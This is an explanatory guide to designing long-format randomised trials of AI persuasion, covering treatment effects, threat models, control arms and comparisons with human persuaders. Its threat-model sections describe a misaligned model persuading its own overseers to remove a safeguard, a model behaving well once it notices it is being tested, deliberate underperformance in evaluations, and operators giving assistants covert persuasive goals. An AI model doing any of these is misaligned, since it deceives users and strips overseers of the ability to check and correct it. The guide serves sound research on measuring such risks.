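# How to design a long-format trial of AI persuasion in human participants

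## What a long-format persuasion trial measures

A long-format persuasion trial tests whether an AI system can change people's views over a long conversation or weeks of use. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a chatbot. At least one version tries to influence them on some issue, and at least one does not. Afterward, everyone answers the same questions and the researchers compare the groups. Some researchers follow up weeks later to see whether any difference has lasted.

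AI persuasion already happens outside studies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that use chatbots to text voters ahead of the midterm elections; a partner at one Democratic firm put its total at over 3 million messages and more than 35,000 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also worry that AI systems with misaligned goals might persuade the people whose job is to audit them. Simulations can measure only part of this influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that a benchmark can count a model's manipulative moves, but manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view.

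### Why a before-and-after change proves little

Suppose a hundred people talk to a chatbot about a new tax, and their average support for it rises by seven points on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbot may not have caused the whole rise. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, those who start with an extreme answer tend to move towards the middle the next time, and answering a question can itself make someone think about the issue. News can also change people's views between surveys. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed American voters about false election claims between 24 October and 4 November 2024, and again between 11 and 15 November, after the presidential election. A study that followed a single group across those dates could not have separated the effect of its materials from the effect of the election result.

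Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran into a milder form of the problem. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers the same five yes-or-no policy questions before and after exposure to a partner's opinions. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, called arms, in which they either chatted with the partner on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs by the partner, who was either a person or a GPT-4 bot. People changed between 18% and 24% of their answers in each arm, and the researchers took this as evidence of persuasion in all four. But no arm answered twice without receiving someone's opinions in between, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. Participants did change their answers more often when the partner disagreed with them, which random wavering would not produce. Some influence is therefore likely, but its size remains unknown.

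### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

The tax example has no record of what the hundred people would have answered without the chatbot. In the usual notation, each participant *i* has two possible final answers, *Y*ᵢ(1) after persuasion and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it, but only one of them can ever be observed. The effect on that person is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0).

Random assignment gets round this for averages. If chance alone decides who meets the persuasive version, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including how much they waver and which news they read. The control group's mean answer then estimates what the treated group's mean would have been. Statisticians call the quantity of interest the average treatment effect:

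average treatment effect = average of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] over all participants

estimate = mean final answer in the treatment arm − mean final answer in the control arm

Here is an invented case with eight people, four in each arm.

| Arm | Final answers | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the tax | 58, 62, 49, 71 | 53 | 60 | +7 |
| Chatbot talks about something else | 52, 60, 47, 65 | 53 | 56 | +3 |

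The estimate is 60 − 56 = 4 percentage points. The other three points of the treated group's rise would probably have happened anyway, because the control group rose by that much with no persuasion at all. (With eight people, luck in who landed in which arm could easily account for the four points too, which is why real trials recruit hundreds or thousands.)

The standard measure of persuasive effect in the field is the difference in mean opinion after treatment between the treatment group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition.

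An average shift of four points could mean that everyone moved by four, or that one person in ten moved by forty. An average can also hide movement, because the shifts may cancel out if a chatbot pushes half its users one way and half the other. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) avoids this cancellation with an index that counts a change as positive when it goes in the direction the chatbot was pushing. It also uses a control condition as the baseline for unspecific change over time.

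An effect is also relative to what the control arm received. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards that favoured one side. The difference between arms is therefore what the AI conversation added to slanted reading, which is narrower than the conversation's whole effect.

Finally, random assignment supports causal comparisons only between the groups it created. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with an AI every weekday for four weeks, and a further 1,506 chat with it once. Both samples came from the same pool, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. The researchers therefore call the comparison between one session and a month of sessions non-causal, although the comparisons within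 each study are randomised.

### Belief, attitude, certainty and behaviour

"Views" covers beliefs, attitudes, certainty and behaviour, which a trial has to measure separately. One of the questions Havin and Kleinman used was whether the state should tax food high in saturated fat. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the tax would reduce heart disease. An attitude is how far the person is for or against something, here the tax. Certainty is how sure the person is of a belief or attitude. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition or giving money to a campaign.

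Researchers do not use "belief" and "attitude" consistently. Akbulut and colleagues call a participant's position on a policy a belief, while Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2026 experiments, call agreement with a policy an attitude. Both groups use a 0 to 100 scale, so it helps to check the question participants answered as well as the label.

The distinctions matter because the four can change independently. Havin and Kleinman found that participants' confidence rose on average after the interaction, and they detected no difference in that rise between people who had changed their opinions and people who had not. A chatbot might leave someone's opinion unchanged but make it harder to change later, and a trial that recorded only opinions would miss that effect.

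Behaviour is even harder to predict from the other measures. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking it over with a chatbot, another person or no one. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found in their last study that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. One plausible reason is that their AI's task was to raise money, whereas the chatbot in the lottery experiment was there to advise.

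Asking participants how they feel about the AI can't replace these measurements. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants moved their rankings closer to the one the AI favoured, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning. They contrast it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion in similar terms, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Exploiting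 a known bias is another, and it can work without any false statements.

If support for a tax rises by four points, the difference in means does not show whether the chatbot cited good evidence or invented it. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues report two quantities. Efficacy is how much the AI's attempts at influence change people, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, which researchers have to count in the transcripts. Across 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

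A 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. Because that increase was small, the result is weak evidence about how persuasive a model would be if it made many more false claims. It does show that researchers cannot tell from the size of a persuasive effect whether a model was manipulative or honest.

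### Three kinds of long format

The phrase "long-format" covers three rather different experiences, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the others.

The shortest long format is a single sustained conversation. Persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and had a median of six turns and 14 minutes in their 2026 experiments. A conversation lets the AI answer objections and say more than it could in a written message. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points further in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Havin and Kleinman found no such gap, but they had only 50 people in each arm and very wide margins of error. The quantity of text seems to explain a good part of the advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to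 human typing speed and message length, its effect fell by 4.2 points.

Over repeated sessions, the AI may draw on earlier conversations with the user, and the user may come to trust the AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who kept the same model and topic throughout. The dataset is useful for studying how such conversations develop, but it cannot be used to estimate the effect of persuasion, because the study had no control arm without persuasion and relied on participants' own reports of how much their opinions had changed.

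The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues provides stronger evidence, although it studied companionship. Some participants used a chatbot adjusted to seek a relationship with them, and others used one adjusted to avoid it. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had raised belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 percentage points relative to the relationship-avoiding ones. A month after a single session, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

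But repeated sessions narrowed the relationship-seeking versions' lead in how engaging people found them, from 11 points at the start to four by the twentieth session. Participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered past chats, but this memory made no detectable difference to most outcomes.

In the third format, participants use the AI in everyday life for weeks. They start the conversations themselves, mostly for reasons unrelated to the trial's topic. This makes covert persuasion possible, in which an AI with an undisclosed goal influences users during conversations they began for other purposes. A long history also gives the AI more information about the user to draw on. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes how ordinary requests, such as for a school essay or a quick weeknight dinner, can add up to a detailed profile of the user.

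People can miss this sort of influence even in a short encounter. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to push sponsored titles, and only 18% detected the persuasion. When the chatbot also concealed its intent, detection fell to 9.5%. Covert influence may or may not grow stronger over weeks of use. The AI has more opportunities to persuade, but the user has more chances to notice, and the topic may rarely come up.

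### From single messages to multi-week trials

Early experiments mostly used a single written message or a tightly structured exchange, such as the 2024 dialogues on conspiracy beliefs (Havin and Kleinman, 2025). Later experiments mostly used live conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had tested it on 76,977 people by mid-2025, and that December *Science* and *Nature* published experiments with voters. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports shifts of almost four points on a 100-point scale in the United States and up to ten in Canada and Poland. The change of format makes old and new results hard to compare. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI about as persuasive as people on average, with much of the variation depending on the model, the topic and whether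 the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Multi-week trials are more recent. The trial by Kirk and colleagues appeared in December 2025, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment on covert political persuasion, followed in November 2026.

### The example trial

The example trial is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. In it, adults use a general AI assistant for six weeks. Some versions of the assistant argue for one side of a low-stakes policy question. The researchers measure participants' views on that question up to 12 weeks afterwards.

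Before they can recruit anyone, the researchers have to decide:

- which harm they want to detect, since an assistant that argues openly and one that hides its aim call for different trials;
- what each arm receives, including what the control participants talk about;
- how to deliver the influence over six weeks of ordinary requests, and how to record whether it reached anyone;
- which beliefs, attitudes and actions to measure, and how to measure certainty alongside them;
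- whom to recruit, how many people they need and how to assign them;
- when to ask again after the six weeks, and how to handle the people who have dropped out by then;
- what to tell participants beforehand, and how to correct any false beliefs they have picked up;
- which results would lead to which conclusion, in writing, before anyone looks at the data.

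## The threat model: which harm the trial is meant to test

The worry that "AI might manipulate people" is too vague for any experiment to confirm or refute. To make it testable, researchers write a threat model, a description of how one particular harm would come about. For a persuasion trial, it must specify who wants to influence whom, about what, through which AI, over how much contact, and with what harmful result. A ten-minute chat between a bot and a stranger about a tax is very weak evidence of whether a model could influence an engineer who has worked alongside it for a year.

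The harmful result is the hardest of the six to include in an experiment, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues settled for small stakes, such as a preference between two fictitious food supplements, partly because minor harm to individuals may add up across a society. A trial therefore usually measures an early step towards the harm, and the threat statement has to spell out the remaining steps. If the feared harm is a swung election, a trial can show that volunteers changed their opinions, but researchers have to assume that the volunteers would vote accordingly and that other voters would react the same way. They should write down these assumptions before the result arrives.

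The table fills in the six parts for four threats that people often lump together.

| | Open campaign bot | Hidden operator goal | Unintended slant | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the influence | A party or lobby group | The company running the assistant | Nobody | The model, pursuing a goal its developers did not intend |
| Through which AI | A chatbot that argues openly | An assistant with a secret instruction | An ordinary assistant as sold | A model at work inside an AI company |
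| On whom | Voters | The assistant's users | The assistant's users | The staff who check the model |
| About what | A vote or a policy | Whatever benefits the company | Any topic on which its answers lean | Whether the model is safe |
| How much contact | One conversation, perhaps a few | Weeks of ordinary use | Months or years of ordinary use | Months of daily work |
| Harmful result | People vote on the strength of false claims | People adopt a view without knowing that anyone pushed it | Opinion drifts across a whole population | Staff remove a safeguard |

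### A campaign that argues openly

The simplest trial is enough to test an openly persuasive bot. It has one conversation, a control arm that chats about something else, and a survey question afterwards. Researchers have run many of these trials. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) concludes from them that AI tends to match or beat expert persuaders at narrow tasks in contrived settings.

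A trial that finds a campaign's chatbot shifted support for a tax by four points has not yet shown harm, because campaigns have always argued for their side. If the fear is that the bot wins people over with false claims, researchers have to check whether what it told them was true. If the fear is that one side can now buy persuasion far more cheaply, researchers should compare the bot's cost per person and effect with those of whatever the campaign would otherwise have used, such as a leaflet or a human canvasser. A trial lasting weeks is worth paying for only if the campaign could plausibly keep people talking to the bot that long.

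### An operator with a hidden goal

An operator is a company that offers an assistant to the public, often one built on another company's model. The operator writes a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that users don't normally see. It could use the prompt to make the assistant favour the operator's own products, or a policy that would help its business.

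A trial of this threat has to last for weeks, because the assistant must wait for a request that gives it a chance to persuade. Participants can't know the trial's aim while it runs. The cleanest comparison is between two copies of the same assistant, one with the hidden instruction and one without, so that nothing else differs between the arms.

Researchers also have to decide how crude the operator's instructions to the model should be. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with two kinds of system prompt and treated them as separate threat models. One gave the model a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, and the other told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The milder prompt may be more realistic, because an operator has to consider that the prompt might leak, and "mention the benefits of this policy where relevant" would look much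 less bad in a newspaper than "make users afraid".

In both versions, though, participants were there to discuss the topic the model was trying to persuade them about, and did so for at least five exchanges. An operator's users come for help with things like recipes and spreadsheets, so a large effect in that set-up doesn't show whether a model's hidden goal would affect them at all.

### A slant that nobody intended

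An assistant whose ordinary answers lean one way can influence people without anyone intending it to. The best direct evidence comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,912 Americans read about two historical events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote either with its default framing or when prompted to use a liberal or conservative one. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

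| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The differences come from unrounded means.) A tenth of a point on this scale corresponds to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The deliberately conservative summaries had about as large an effect as the default ones, but in the opposite direction.

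This result is suggestive but fragile. When Shu and colleagues split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. The experiment covered two events and one model from 2024, and people read a text instead of holding a conversation. It also had no baseline known to be neutral. GPT-4o's summaries left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, which could mean that GPT-4o leans left, Wikipedia leans right, or both. Every trial of unintended slant has this problem, because no unslanted assistant exists to use as a control.

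*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the experiment, suggests that these modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Only a trial with repeated contact could test that.

The slant may also depend on who is asking. In November 2026, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a preliminary audit of ChatGPT's answers to election questions. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the midterms. Each user's own account received the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had drawn on memory.

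Asking twice in each setting helped because ChatGPT's answers can vary even when the setting stays the same. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 SD more than two answers in the same setting did, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party. The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised.

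A constant bias in an AI judge would not affect the comparison, because it would shift the ratings of both versions of an answer by the same amount. Which candidate an answer names first can be measured without a judge. For Democratic users, switching memory on cut the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%. For Republican users, there was no clear change.

The Princeton CITP team measured the assistant's answers, not users' beliefs, so nobody knows yet whether a lean this small changes anyone's mind. A long-format trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use an assistant with its memory on or off for some weeks. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 SD towards the Democratic side, and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 SD towards the Republican side. If opinions followed, the two shifts would nearly cancel out in a simple average, so the trial would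 have to score each person's movement towards or away from their own side.

Calling a harm "unintended" is a guess about the company's intentions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports an audit of a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. The audit found a pro-life bias in the feature's output on abortion and traced it to specific design choices. Outsiders often can't tell whether such choices were meant to produce a bias. A trial of the finished product can measure the effect on users either way, but it won't settle whether the company had a hidden goal.

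### A misaligned model and its overseers

In the last threat, a model with goals its developers did not intend tries to persuade the people whose job is to catch it. The relevant participants are engineers and auditors, or at least people with similar training, and the outcome is a decision they make. A trial might have them review a model's work over several weeks and then decide whether to give it more access. In one arm, the model would be secretly instructed to win that access.

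An average effect can mislead here, because the harm depends on how the company takes decisions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model can win over any given overseer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and that ten people each have the power to switch off a safeguard. The chance that it wins over at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If all ten had to agree, the chance would be almost zero. An average shift of two points on a trust scale would not show either figure.

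A misaligned model might also behave well during the trial because it has noticed that it is in one. For now, researchers can measure how persuasive a misaligned model could be by telling a model to act like one. A persuasion trial can't determine whether a given model is misaligned.

### Capability or behaviour as deployed

The same distinction applies to the other threats. Efficacy and propensity need separate tests because they answer different questions. The average shift across an assistant's users depends on how often it tries at all, as well as on how far it moves people when it does:

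average shift per user = share of users on whom the AI tries × average shift among them

A model that moves people by five points but tries to persuade only one user in a thousand shifts its users by 0.005 points on average. A model that moves people by half a point but tries with everyone shifts them by 0.5. When an operator orders the persuasion, the model will presumably try with nearly everyone it can, so efficacy matters most. With an unintended slant, there is no order, so the question is what the assistant does without being told to persuade.

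The two tests also need different data. Efficacy tests need human participants and random assignment, while propensity tests need transcripts, which researchers can score in bulk. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the prompt demanded manipulation and in 8.8% when it only supplied a goal. Counting cues alone would have made the first prompt look more than three times as bad, but the two prompts did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or behaviour on public policy.

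Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while disparaging an outside group was correlated with more. These are correlations within conversations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Conversations with simulated participants contained more cues than those with real ones, so a propensity score from simulations alone may be too high.

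A trial can measure capability, meaning how persuasive a model is when strongly instructed to persuade, with its safeguards weakened or absent, or it can measure how the deployed product behaves with its usual prompts and safeguards. Either is legitimate, but the trial report must state which was measured. If a model fails to persuade anyone even under strong instruction, that is fairly reassuring about everyday use as well. A large effect under those conditions, however, does not show that the product influences its ordinary users. If the deployed product persuades nobody, a determined operator with a better prompt might still succeed.

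The two are easy to confuse. Gemini did worst on health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards may have made its conversations on that subject dull and repetitive. If so, the health result partly measures the safeguards and shouldn't be read as a limit on what the model could do without them.

Researchers can also fail to elicit a model's best performance. Linch points to GPT-4o's results on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments against those of forum users, it scored around the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich covertly used it on the forum itself, it reached the 98th, partly by inventing personal histories. Raters' scores and changed minds are different measures, so weak testing can't account for the whole gap. But ethics committees forbid tactics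 that a malicious operator would use, so even a strong trial may underestimate capability.

### What current frameworks ask for

Developers and regulators have written their own descriptions of the threat, and a trial meant to inform them has to match their wording. The closest match to a long-format trial is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. The framework contains "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior over the course of interactions in high-stakes settings that Google has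 identified, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow.

In that definition, "over the course of interactions" makes the amount of contact part of the threat, and "beliefs and behavior" means that a survey alone is not enough. Google explains "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI, so a trial whose control group chats with a neutral AI would measure something slightly different from what the definition describes. Google also classifies the level as misuse, which excludes unintended slant, and covers models that might undermine human control in a separate part of the framework. It calls the manipulation level exploratory and says that it may change substantially. Google DeepMind told Axios that its new manipulation tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

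Definitions of "manipulation" differ somewhat even within Google. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes it as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm, whatever the person chooses. A trial using King's definition has to show that participants made harmful choices, while transcripts could be enough to show harm under the broader definition.

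The European Union's definition is wider than Google's. The safety chapter of its voluntary code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It singles out multi-turn interactions and influence that people don't notice or can't reasonably detect, which fits the hidden operator goal almost exactly. The decision-makers could also include a model's overseers. An accidental slant is hard to call strategic, though companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that harmful manipulation is one of four risks these companies must always assess.

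The EU code's testing rules cover both a model's capabilities and its behaviour in deployment, and the code lists the capability to manipulate and the tendency to manipulate as separate sources of risk. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also test the model under conditions that match how the developer expects it to be used, and guard against it deliberately underperforming. A company could hardly meet all these requirements with a single trial.

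OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document. The first version had a persuasion category, whose highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An average shift could not establish that a model had reached this level, which depends on what share of people the model can move and how far. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now handles persuasion risk through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it wrote in *Pacing model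 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model might reach the highest cybersecurity level.

OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework on the grounds that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and argues that the need for society as a whole to respond does not remove the developer's responsibility. Either way, the framework sets no level for persuasion that the results of a trial on an OpenAI model could be compared with.

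Mowshowitz added that similar frameworks at other laboratories did not cover persuasion. This was true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, though Anthropic has studied persuasion outside that policy. Linch cites Anthropic's 2024 benchmark, which found its Claude 3 model's arguments roughly as persuasive as those written by people.

### The claim in the example trial

The researchers in the example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) choose a hidden operator goal as the threat to study. They test the claim that an operator's hidden instruction moves users' views by at least 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and that the shift is still present 12 weeks after use ends. The assistant, its users, the policy question and the six weeks of contact are as already described. The harm is a lasting change of view that people did not know anyone was seeking. A low-stakes question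 lets the researchers avoid doing real damage, but they must then make an assumption about how the result would carry over to questions that matter more.

The claim is about what the assistant can do when an operator instructs it to persuade. It does not cover how often operators give such instructions or whether the assistant would favor one side without them. A six-point shift that had disappeared by week 12 would not support the claim, and neither would a lasting shift of one point.

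## Treatment and control arms

A shift of 2.5 points always means 2.5 points more than in some other group. Researchers can compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who did nothing, people who chatted to an AI about gardening, or people who heard the same case from a canvasser. Each comparison will probably give a different number, and all of them can be right because each measures a different effect.

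| Persuasive AI compared with | What the difference shows | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Whether the whole encounter changed views | The AI's arguments from the effect of spending time on the topic, or of chatting to an AI at all |
| An active control, which talks to an AI about something unrelated | What a persuasive conversation does beyond an ordinary chat | The arguments from the effect of thinking about the topic |
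| An unmodified assistant | What the instruction to persuade adds | Better arguments from a greater number of them |
| A static text with the same arguments | What the back-and-forth adds | Tailored answers from the extra time a conversation takes |
| A human persuader | Whether the AI does better than a person given the same task | The AI's skill from its speed |

### What the control participants do

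*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports a trial of AI avatars and environmentally friendly shopping, with five conversational arms and a sixth with no conversation. Everyone chose between pairs of products before and after. If only the people who met an avatar chose greener products the second time, the session as a whole worked, but it may have worked mainly by reminding them of the environment rather than through the avatar's arguments. Extra arms also leave fewer participants in each. At one session in August 2026, each conversational arm had 13 to 21 people with complete records.

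The shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* show why an intermediate arm is useful. Of participants who looked for a book with an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored title. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. If the experiments had compared only the search engine and the persuasive chatbot, they would have found a gap of 38.8 points but not how much of it came from replacing the search engine with a chatbot. The neutral chatbot accounts for only 4.4 of those points, which is not statistically significant, and the instruction to persuade accounts for the other 34.4.

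An unmodified assistant is a useful control, but it may not be neutral. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment in which 616 people in Britain spoke aloud with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the assistant opinions but didn't tell it to persuade anyone, because they thought this was closer to everyday use. A trial could include such an arm to distinguish the effect of an assistant that has a view from the effect of one that tries to persuade people of it.

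### Static text and conversation

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation moved opinions more than a 200-word message did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The messages alone must therefore have moved opinions by about seven points, so most of the effect did not require conversation.

In two health trials, researchers found no advantage for conversation. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested government leaflets and three-minute chatbot conversations on parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 SD relative to no intervention, and the two chatbots raised it by 0.48 and 0.33 SD. Only the leaflets still had a detectable effect 45 days later.

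*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) had four arms: a chatbot, a single message written by AI, patient material written by experts, and no message. These were the effects on people's intention to take a stool test:

| Arm | Rise over no message (points) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 12.9 |
| Single AI message | 11.9 |
| Expert material | 7.1 |

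The chatbot beat the expert material by almost six points, but the single AI-written message did nearly as well as the chatbot, with an estimated difference of 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 5.5). Without the AI-message arm, the researchers might well have credited the conversation for the chatbot's advantage over the expert material.

None of these trials held the arguments constant, so the text and the conversation differed in content as well as format. A trial can fix this by pairing each reader with a participant in the conversation arm and rewriting the AI's side of that conversation as an article. Both people then see the same claims, but only one can reply. The article may suit its reader less well than the conversation suited the other participant, but tailoring is part of what a conversation adds.

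### Human persuaders

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders is a set of 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals by answering three questions on a 0 to 100 scale, which were averaged into one score. As each person arrived, the software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control. Control participants chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Each conversation lasted two to ten turns, and participants then answered the same three questions again.

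Weak human persuaders would have made AI look more persuasive than it is, so the researchers recruited several kinds of persuader and paid them to try hard. They selected the best lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, of whom roughly the top tenth qualified. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

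| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Effect over active control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
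| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Payments per conversation rose with the person's persuasiveness relative to AI. These are immediate effects, and most had faded at a follow-up months later.

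AI's lead over lay people was nearly twice its lead over debaters. A trial with only lay people as the human arm would have been sound, but a reader could easily have mistaken its result for a comparison with humans in general. Even so, AI's advantage did not depend on weak individuals lowering the human averages. In the first two studies, the highest estimated effect for any one person was 9.9 points, four points below AI's.

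The coached debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The last two rows of the table use different AI results, so the half-point difference between them doesn't show how much coaching narrowed the gap. The 4.6 is measured against AI's average over three studies, and the 4.1 against AI in the coached debaters' own study. In the original study, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points. Their own effect rose by 1.0 point after coaching, which is not statistically significant. The researchers also didn't randomly assign debaters to coaching; 43 of the 56 came back, with more experience of the task than they had the first time. The comparison between coached debaters and AI in the same study doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

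All the human persuaders had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend would be.

### Holding AI to human speed and length

The AI's replies in these conversations averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added an arm in which the AI had to roughly match the debaters' message length and response time.

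The waiting was easy to impose, but the models only loosely followed instructions about length. The researchers therefore adjusted the target every day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' mean message length, *M* is the model's mean length so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. As an invented example, suppose the debaters average 50 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through the study. The next target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring the model's final average down to 50. The actual messages in this arm averaged 55 words.

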